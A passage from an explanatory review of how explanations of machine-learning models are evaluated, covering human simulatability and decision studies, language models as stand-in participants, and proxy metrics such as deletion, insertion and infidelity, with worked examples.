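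In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for each changed input twice, first without and then with an explanation of its original output. The model had classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". The attribution method LIME had given most of the weight to "funny" and "moment". Both words were still there, which suggested that the output would stay positive, and it did. Students who saw explanations from LIME or one other method got 5 of 6 answers right, up from 3 of 6 before seeing them.

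### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

LIME's explanations include an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees one for a test input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs for explanation and testing. In their own tests, they avoided this problem by explaining only the learning examples in the forward test and only the original inputs in the counterfactual test.

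The drawback of taking the explanation away is that the experiment then also tests memory. Some students told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured this effect. Their 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines, with the help of a decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two. People who had learned from the tree were right 78.7% of the time on mushrooms when they could see it and 63.9% when they could not. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. People who had learned from weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them.

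The higher scores are hard to interpret because a test with the explanation on screen mainly measures whether people can read the explanation. The researchers chose inputs for which the tree agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a participant could score 90% just by following the branches.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the explanation on screen but designed it so that it could not reveal the answer. Participants saw a jagged line that belonged to class A if it contained a particular peak and class B if it contained a particular valley. A heatmap marked where to look, but participants still had to work out the class from the line's shape there.

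People can also score well by ignoring the explanation and giving the answer they think is correct. Hase and Bansal's income model was right about 83% of the time, so on ordinary data someone who always knew the true answer would predict the model with about 83% accuracy. To prevent this, they selected inputs so that the model was right on half of them. They also made students answer every question, because a method that explained only a few easy cases would look better than it was if students could skip the rest.

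Finally, the experiment needs a separate control group that sees the same examples without explanations, because people also learn from the examples themselves. Hase and Bansal compared each student's second round with the first and attributed any improvement to the explanations. But the students had also seen the examples and questions a second time, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of the gains.

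### How much explanations help

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers and compared five methods. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly always produces the same output when it applies, and Decision Boundary, which changes the input step by step until the output flips. Prototype compares the input with a similar known example, and Composite combines the other four methods. The table shows the gain in percentage points with its 95% margin of error. The review and income columns each combine both kinds of test, and the other two columns each combine both kinds of data.

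| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

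Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. With 20 estimates and the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if no method worked, so the evidence for these two is modest. Prototype also makes its own predictions, so its result is not a clean comparison between explanations of the same model.

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used a separate control group. They showed 127 people a simulated app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first judged 40 cases, and after each answer they saw the app's decision with one of three messages:

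- **Counterfactual:** John drank 4 units, but with only 3 he would have been under the limit.
- **Causal:** John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- **Control:** John is over the limit.

They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, and it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for participants, presents these figures as accuracy after training, but they are averages over both phases.

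The control group also shows how much people learn without explanations. Accuracy on questions about gender and stomach fullness rose between the two phases, and the rise did not depend on which message people had seen. Without a control group, researchers could easily have credited the explanations for this improvement.

The counterfactual message may have worked better because it contains more information. It shows that 3 units would have been under the limit, whereas the causal message only repeats a number already on the screen. The result is therefore weak evidence that people learn better from an explanation because it is counterfactual.

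Language models' explanations of their own answers have produced similarly small gains. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer a changed version of a yes-or-no question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% when they saw only the original question and GPT-4's answer to 63.4% once they also saw its explanation.

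The gain depended on how the researchers changed the question. Accuracy rose six points when they added background facts but fell two points on questions rewritten by GPT-3.5. When they changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", people were already right 82% of the time, which left little room for improvement. An explanation's score therefore depends partly on the choice of test questions.

The best format for an explanation also varies. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, the tree worked better than the weights for mushrooms when people could see the explanation, but the weights worked better for wine when they could not. The researchers also asked people to change one feature to flip the network's output. For wine, people who had learned from the weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those who had learned from the tree. No group went without explanations, so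 the study does not show how much either format helps.

### Whether people know what they have learned

Asking people whether an explanation helped them would take much less effort than testing them. The students in Hase and Bansal's study rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". If these ratings reflected real gains, students should have made better predictions after seeing explanations they rated highly.

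The researchers found no evidence that students predicted the model more accurately when they rated explanations higher. Raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for income. These ranges allow for a modest relationship, but students gave Composite some of the highest ratings even though it brought no clear gain in accuracy.

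In other experiments, people's confidence in explanations and satisfaction with them also did not match their accuracy. In Hong and Roth's study, average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 while accuracy barely changed. One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about whether police officers' work is dangerous, then switched to a wrong prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants trusted counterfactual explanations more than causal ones and were more satisfied with them, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

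### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

One might expect people who can predict a model to also notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or did not. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions, so that only the presentation differed. The formula was a completely faithful explanation because it was the model itself.

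In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, because it stayed on the screen and they could calculate the answer. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen a formula corrected this mistake less than people who had not. People also did not follow the simple, visible model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

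In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. The fourth used only the two-feature model and didn't ask people to guess its prediction. The formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, but there was no significant difference when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment. People can predict the model from its formula alone, but to notice a mistake they also have to think about what a third bathroom is worth in a one-bedroom apartment.

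### A false explanation that predicts well

Hase and Bansal argue that a person's ability to predict a model's behaviour indicates that they understand why the model produces its outputs. However, people can also predict a model's behaviour perfectly using a false explanation.

A loan scorer computes f = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × savings and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Suppose everyone has savings of 10, and people earn 50 in the north and 30 in the south. Participants read that "the model approves applicants because they live in the north." This explanation is false because the formula has no term for postcode.

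| Applicant | Model's decision | Prediction from the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| North, income 50 | 28, approve | approve |
| South, income 30 | 18, refuse | refuse |
| North, income 30 | 18, refuse | approve |
| South, income 50 | 28, approve | refuse |

If the test uses only real applicants, it contains only the first two rows, and the false explanation predicts every decision correctly. If people score 70% without an explanation, the false one can therefore raise their score by 30 points. The true explanation, that the model approves applicants who earn 34 or more, cannot raise it by more than that. People might even score higher with the false explanation, because "north" is easier to remember than a threshold.

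A counterfactual test can expose the false explanation only if it changes postcode and salary separately. If the researcher moves a southern applicant north and also gives them a northern salary, someone relying on the false explanation will still predict the model's output correctly, but they will get it wrong if only the postcode changes.

A gain therefore shows that an explanation contains usable information about the model's behaviour on inputs like those in the test. The gain is evidence for the stated cause only if the test includes inputs on which other plausible explanations would lead to different predictions. Hong and Roth similarly acknowledge that a self-explanation can improve people's predictions without being faithful. Even perfect prediction on every input would not establish a claim about a network's internal mechanism. Two different algorithms fitted the small XOR network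 described earlier, and both gave the same outputs.

Baer and colleagues found that people can also predict well while holding a false belief about the cause. They simulated the AI's decisions with a known rule, so they could check what participants said about it. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of these 23 correctly described local peaks or valleys, nine described something else, and two gave no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the right pattern without being able to put it into words, but the researchers could not have detected a false belief from the predictions alone.

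If researchers know what the model used, they can instead ask participants about it directly. Schuessler and colleagues did this in their study of abstract animals, where most participants missed the planted clues. Participants judged statements about what the model used, some of them false. Most recognised that it used the position of the arms, and 83% correctly rejected the claim that it used the background. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) uses the same kind of images to evaluate explanations by whether people can discover such biases.

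### What it means when there is no gain

An explanation may bring no measurable gain because it is bad, because people cannot use the display, or because the experiment has too few participants.

Sample size is the easiest of these to check. Hase and Bansal ran only about four tests for each combination of method and data. Their estimate for LIME on reviews, 1.0 ± 9.6, is compatible with a loss of nearly nine points or a gain of more than ten. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

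n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²,

where n is the number of people needed in each group, σ is how much individual scores vary (their standard deviation) and δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In one of Baer and colleagues' groups, σ was about 18 percentage points. To detect a gain of 5 points with that much variation, a researcher would need about 200 people in each group.

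Baer and colleagues had about 50 in each of four groups, enough to detect a difference of about nine points. They varied how much of the heatmap covered the part of the line that determined the class:

| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Neither the drop from 100% to 85% overlap nor the drop from 70% to 55% was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a loss of ten points would matter, and they tested whether they could rule out a loss that large. They ruled it out for the drop from 70% to 55% and concluded that there was no meaningful difference. They called the result for the drop from 100% to 85% inconclusive, because the true loss might have been almost 15 points or nothing.

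Confusion about the display is harder to rule out. Even with fully correct heatmaps, 28 of the 51 participants gave fewer than 16 correct answers. When asked about the AI's pattern, 23 people across all four groups described only the heatmap, not the line underneath it. A more accurate heatmap might not have helped them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people and turned away another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Such screening reduces confusion about the display, but the results may not apply to the people it excludes.

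To tell a bad explanation from a bad display, researchers can add a group that sees an explanation known to be correct, in the same format. If that group predicts the model no better than people without explanations, researchers cannot conclude that the method being tested is at fault. If the group improves and people who see the method's explanations do not, the method is probably at fault, provided the samples are large enough. This comparison requires data or a model for which the correct explanation is known, so researchers cannot use it for most trained models.

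## Testing whether people make better decisions

Outcome studies measure how well people do practical tasks, such as deciding whether to block a payment, finding out what is wrong with a model or working out how to get a loan. Participants in the simulatability experiments instead had to predict a model's output, which few people ever have to do.

The comparison group should see the model's output without an explanation, because the output alone may improve decisions. Lundberg and colleagues found that anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) object in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that this comparison does not show whether the explanations helped.

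### Reviewing payments for fraud

One online retailer uses a model to score each payment's risk of fraud. Its system automatically approves low-risk payments and blocks high-risk ones, and human analysts review most of the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three of these analysts to review past payments in three stages. The analysts saw only the payment details in the first stage, the details and the model's score in the second, and both of these plus an explanation of the score in the third. Each explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models made of decision trees) and listed the six features that contributed most to the score.

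With the score, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half the payments were fraudulent. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%. This suggests that explanations partly offset the loss of accuracy caused by the score, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later mistakenly described it as significant.

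In their follow-up, Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three analysts and made the task more realistic. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's own data, and analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two sham explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

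They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, which they call percent dollar regret. With the costs they chose, it is

regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments).

A legitimate payment counts for four times its value because the customer may come back and spend more. Blocking it costs less than that because many customers pay another way. If an analyst approves 100 payments of equal size and 15 are fraudulent, the analyst's accuracy is 85%, which is higher than in any condition of the experiment, but the regret is 45/340, or 13%, which is worse than in any of them.

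| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, follow-up | Seconds per payment, follow-up | Regret, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
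| Score and random features | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Regret barely changed because the score mainly stopped analysts from blocking legitimate payments, which is the cheaper mistake. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or regret, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower than they were with the score alone. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones.

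The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although regret was highest with LIME. They were less confident with the sham explanations, so they could tell something was wrong, but this did not affect how well they did the task.

The new measure cannot be the only reason the conclusion changed, since the score's effect on plain accuracy also reversed. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most. In their experiment, all three analysts saw the conditions in a similar order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the sham explanations last, and may have learned to ignore explanations along the way. Even the gap of 2.7 points in regret between LIME and the score alone was not significant, so the experiment could also have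 missed a benefit of that size.

### Explanations across many experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it depends less on three analysts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. A g of about 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

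The meta-analysis "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. The paper suggests that people who are worse than the AI at a task may also be bad at judging when to trust it, which is a judgment explanations are supposed to improve.

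There was little sign that they did:

| Compared with | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Neither difference was significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations. But they were comparing different experiments, whose tasks and participants varied greatly. The average could also be near zero because explanations helped in some settings and did harm in others.

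A newer analysis suggests the opposite. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This part of the analysis, which the team calls exploratory, tested many factors without correcting for their number. Experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using a stronger AI. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same AI to two randomly chosen groups and show explanations to only one.

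### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Engineers also use explanations to check a model before anyone relies on it. A common fault is depending on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. For example, a model that reads X-rays may rely on a tag showing which hospital took them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted signals of this kind, including a tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model had learned a signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the model switched its prediction to the class associated with that signal. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

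They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
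|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV explanations rejected the faulty model, and TCAV requires somebody to name the suspicious concept in advance. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not work for faults the user does not already suspect. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the table supports, because all three explanations lowered the unwarned participants' rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3.

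Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. When the researchers put a tag on an image, several heatmap methods highlighted it even for models that ignored tags. An engineer who trusted such a heatmap might spend weeks trying to remove a dependence on tags that the model didn't have.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well a method reveals unknown spurious signals, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some methods may be effective. Both conclusions could be right, since an explanation may contain evidence of a fault without people noticing it.

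### Repairing a model

Once people know that a model performs poorly, an explanation may help them improve it. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *EXMOS*, tested this with 70 healthcare professionals and a model that predicts diabetes. Participants changed the training data, retrained the model and saw whether it became more accurate. Each used one of three dashboards:

- **Data-centric:** charts of the training data and warnings about problems with its quality.
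- **Model-centric:** SHAP-based importance scores and simple rules that approximate the model.
- **Hybrid:** both kinds of information.

The hybrid dashboard led to significantly more accurate models than either of the other dashboards. Bhattacharya and colleagues found the model-centric explanations insufficient on their own, because people could not work out from them what to do. For example, a doctor who learns that blood sugar has the most influence on the model's predictions still doesn't know which records to fix.

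The study ranks three dashboards, but it had no comparison group without a dashboard, so it can't show how much any of them helped. The data-centric dashboard was the more helpful of the two single dashboards even though it describes the training data and not what caused a particular output, which illustrates how different usefulness and causal explanation can be.

### Acting on advice

When a counterfactual explanation serves as advice to a rejected applicant, researchers call it recourse. They usually look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, because they assume people are most willing to make small changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this assumption with 362 participants in Japan. The participants imagined that an AI system had refused them a loan, then rated how willing they would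 be to follow several suggestions.

Kenny and colleagues summarise the result as a moderate correlation between willingness and the size of the change, so the smallest change is an unreliable guide to what people will do. The participants' comments suggest this is partly because the kind of change matters too. One wrote, "If it was just working hours, I'd do it in a heartbeat".

An explanation that involves a very small change can be easy to act on, but it may also make the refusal seem unreasonable and leave the applicant feeling badly treated. One participant wrote "That's it?" and rated the rejection 2 out of 7 for acceptability.

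Advice is worth something only if people follow it and benefit from it. Kenny and colleagues therefore define its value as the average of

(1 if the person follows the advice, otherwise 0) × (benefit to that person).

If 60% of applicants follow an easy suggestion that is worth £1,000 to each person who follows it, its average value is £600 per applicant. A suggestion worth £2,000 that only 20% follow has an average value of £400. Tominaga and colleagues measured how willing people said they would be to follow suggestions in an imagined situation, which is only part of what determines how many would actually follow them.

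### Replacing the participants with language models

Studies with people are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 128, or 0.7%, reported a human study of any kind. The search may have missed studies described in unusual terms, but many of the 128 may not have measured the outcome of a real task.

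Kenny and colleagues tested whether multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could be a cheaper substitute for human participants. They gave 14 models tasks adapted from five published human studies. The models played Warren and colleagues' learners, Bhattacharya and colleagues' healthcare professionals and Tominaga and colleagues' loan applicants. They also guessed people's incomes with an AI's help, and rated how likely they were to see a film after reading why a website recommended it.

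The aim was to reproduce the order of the explanations, from most to least helpful, rather than the exact scores. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of explanations and d is the difference between an explanation's two ranks, one from people and one from the language model. (This form assumes no ties.) Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1.

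A language model can get every score wrong and still get the order right. Let μ(i) be the average human score with explanation i, and ε(i) the language model's error, which is its own average minus the human one. If people do better with explanation i than with j, the language model is certain to agree when

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < μ(i) − μ(j).

Participants in Warren and colleagues' study scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones. A language model that overestimated these scores by 20 and 19 points would produce 83.6% and 80.4%, keeping the order the same. If it overestimated them by 20 and 23 points, it would produce 83.6% and 84.4%, reversing the order. A language model can therefore rank explanations correctly if it overestimates the scores by similar amounts, but researchers cannot check this in a new study without the human scores they hoped to avoid collecting.

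| Task | Average ρ | Range over 14 models | Models with a 95% interval wholly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating films | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 | 13 |
| Learning from explanations | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 11 |
| Guessing incomes | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Improving a model | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 5 |
| Acting on loan advice | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 | 14 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the tasks compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in only six orders, and half of those give a ρ of at least 0.5, so a language model that ranked the explanations at random would often seem to agree with people. Exact matches are more convincing. In the learning task, eight of the 14 models reproduced the full order, while only two or three would be expected to by chance.

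The human order may also be partly due to chance. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations, but Kenny and colleagues treat the published order as correct. The loan task has a different problem. Its ρ measures whether a language model becomes less willing as the change gets larger, not how closely the model matches people. People's willingness followed this pattern only moderately, so the model with the highest ρ may not be the one most like them.

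The income task also lacks a comparison that outcome studies need, between showing people the AI's prediction alone and showing it with an explanation. Its control condition showed no prediction, so any gain could come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

Kenny and colleagues report two failures. In a companion task, the models identified people's professions from short biographies so well unaided that explanations could help little, and the researchers left this task out of their main results. Several models also did badly on the diabetes task, including Claude 4.8 Opus, which matched the human order perfectly on learning and incomes but scored −0.50 here. The researchers had measured accuracy on only 116 patients. Of the 420 attempts to improve the classifier that they examined, 40 set a new record for their run, 19 of them by getting just one more patient right.

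Collecting more answers from a language model makes its ranking of explanations more stable but no closer to the human ranking. Agreement was generally better when the differences between explanations in the human studies were large. Language models are therefore least reliable for close comparisons, which also require the most human participants. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to choose which explanations to test on people, and the results do not support relying on them for more than that.

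### Useful explanations and true ones

An explanation can improve decisions without being true, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example of random highlights, and it may only need to be persuasive. Suppose loan officers judge 60% of applications correctly, a model judges 80% correctly, and the officers mostly ignore it. Any explanation that persuades them to follow the model will bring them closer to 80%. "This applicant lives in a district where few people repay" might persuade them even if the model never uses the postcode. If the model were right only half the time, the same false explanation would make their decisions worse.

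Persuasive explanations can also hide a model's faults. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that explanations can manipulate people into trusting biased models.

An explanation can also be faithful without being helpful. The retailer's fraud model combines many decision trees, and a printout of them all would be a completely faithful explanation, but an analyst who spends about a minute on each payment couldn't use it. Even a short, faithful explanation can distract people from an obvious mistake, as the formula for apartment prices did.

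An outcome study can test whether an explanation's content matters by comparing it with a sham explanation in the same format. If people make better decisions with the real one, the content must matter, not just the presence of an explanation on the screen. The fraud analysts showed no such difference. But even a clear advantage over a sham would not prove that the explanation's causal claim is true. The false explanation "because they live in the north" could easily lead to better decisions than one citing a randomly chosen feature, since the district is a clue to an applicant's income.

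## Proxy metrics for explanations of inputs

Most of the human experiments described above had between a few dozen and a few hundred participants. A program can score thousands of explanations using only the model and some inputs. Most metrics for feature attributions assume that if a feature matters to an output, removing it should change the output. The metrics differ in how they remove features and what they measure afterwards, and these choices can reverse a ranking of explanation methods.

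### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined two metrics that became standard for heatmaps. They wanted to test whether a heatmap shows what caused the model's answer, not whether it matches what a person would point to. If a model recognises a car partly by the road underneath it, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct but will score badly against a box drawn around the car.

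The deletion metric takes a model, an input and a ranking of the input's features:

1. Record the probability the model gives to its original answer.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with a baseline value and run the model again.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature has gone.
4. Plot the probability against the share of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell as soon as the top features were removed. Insertion instead starts from an input that contains only baseline values and adds the real features in order of rank, so a large area is good.

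Take a model with four features,

f = 0.04a + 0.1b + 0.02c + 0.05d,

and the input a = 10, b = 3, c = 10, d = 2. The features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the output is 1. One explanation ranks the features by contribution: a, b, c, d. Another ranks them by slope, which is how much the output changes per unit of the feature: b, d, a, c. The table compares them with two baselines, first zero and then the average values of the features, which are 9, 2, 9 and 1.

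| Ranking | Baseline | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deletions | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contribution | Zero | 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.375 |
| By slope | Zero | 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 0.5 |
| By contribution | Average | 1, 0.96, 0.86, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.889 |
| By slope | Average | 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.864 |

The first explanation scores better when the baseline is zero and the second scores better when it is the average, though neither contains a mistake. Insertion from zero gives the first explanation 0.625 and the second 0.5, so it ranks them in the same order as deletion from zero.

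Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for linear models in general. Methods that take account of a feature's value get the best possible deletion score when "removing" the feature means setting it to zero, while methods based on the slope alone do so when it means adding random noise. The researchers also scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using an ordinary image classifier. The ranking depended heavily on the baseline, meaning whatever replaced the removed pixels, such as noise, a single colour or shuffled neighbours. Someone could therefore look for a baseline that favours the method they prefer.

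The shape of a heatmap also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper that introduces its own explanation method, reports that spread-out heatmaps do better on insertion and sharper ones do better on deletion. Both metrics use only the order in which an explanation ranks the features, so importance values of 100, 3, 2 and 1 get the same score as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

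For text, the usual metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Here an explanation is a set of words r taken from the text x, and m is the probability the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a model gives a film review a 70% probability of being positive. The probability falls to 40% without the highlighted words and to 65% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.3 (higher is better), and sufficiency is the second, 0.05 (lower is better). If a method scores every word instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

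They also report results for random scores as a baseline. On film reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, LIME had 0.187, and attention weights, which the network uses to combine words, had 0.129. But attention agreed better than LIME with the words that people marked as evidence. So if the metrics do measure faithfulness, they can distinguish it from plausibility.

Redundant words make that doubtful. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for the model to predict a positive rating, the model behaves like the OR model described earlier. An explanation that highlights only "superb" has perfect sufficiency, because that word alone gives the same prediction, but zero comprehensiveness, because deleting it doesn't change the prediction.

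Some results are also hard to interpret. On one question-answering dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.154, meaning the model was more confident when given only the few words LIME selected than when given the whole passage. LIME may have picked out the decisive evidence, or the model may behave oddly when given disconnected words.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that uses the size of the scores as well as their order:

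infidelity = E[ ( I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

I is a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input, and φ is the list of feature scores. I · φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the change in output that the explanation predicts. The rest of the formula is the actual change in output. A perfect result is zero, which means the predicted and actual changes match.

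In the four-feature model, lowering b by 1 lowers the output by 0.1. An explanation that gives b its slope, 0.1, predicts this exactly. An explanation that gives b its contribution, 0.3, predicts a fall of 0.3 and gets a squared error of 0.04. This penalty is unfair, because 0.3 is the correct effect of setting b to zero. Yeh and colleagues therefore advise comparing these two kinds of score separately.

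The best explanation also depends on the changes the researcher chooses. Yeh and colleagues proved the following, after rescaling the scores where necessary:

| Change to the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The slope |
| Setting one feature to zero | The effect of deleting that feature |
| Setting randomly chosen groups of features to zero, with suitable probabilities | The Shapley value |
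| Setting every feature to its baseline at once | Any complete method |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that complete methods pass the test in the last row trivially, because their scores add up to the total change by definition. Integrated Gradients therefore gets a perfect score on that test, although Bilodeau and colleagues found that it was often close to guessing when used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output.

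Infidelity can show how well a method computes the quantity that the researcher chose, but not whether that quantity is the right definition of importance. A score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which changes to the input were used.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Each of these tests sets some inputs to chosen values and runs the model, so each measures a real causal effect on the model's output. But the edits create out-of-distribution inputs, the problem FunnyBirds avoided by including birds with missing parts in the training data.

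Petsiuk and colleagues already knew that a model may report a balloon when someone adds an oval piece of a photograph to a blank canvas. They reduced this problem for insertion by starting from a blurred version of the photograph. For deletion they used plain grey, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

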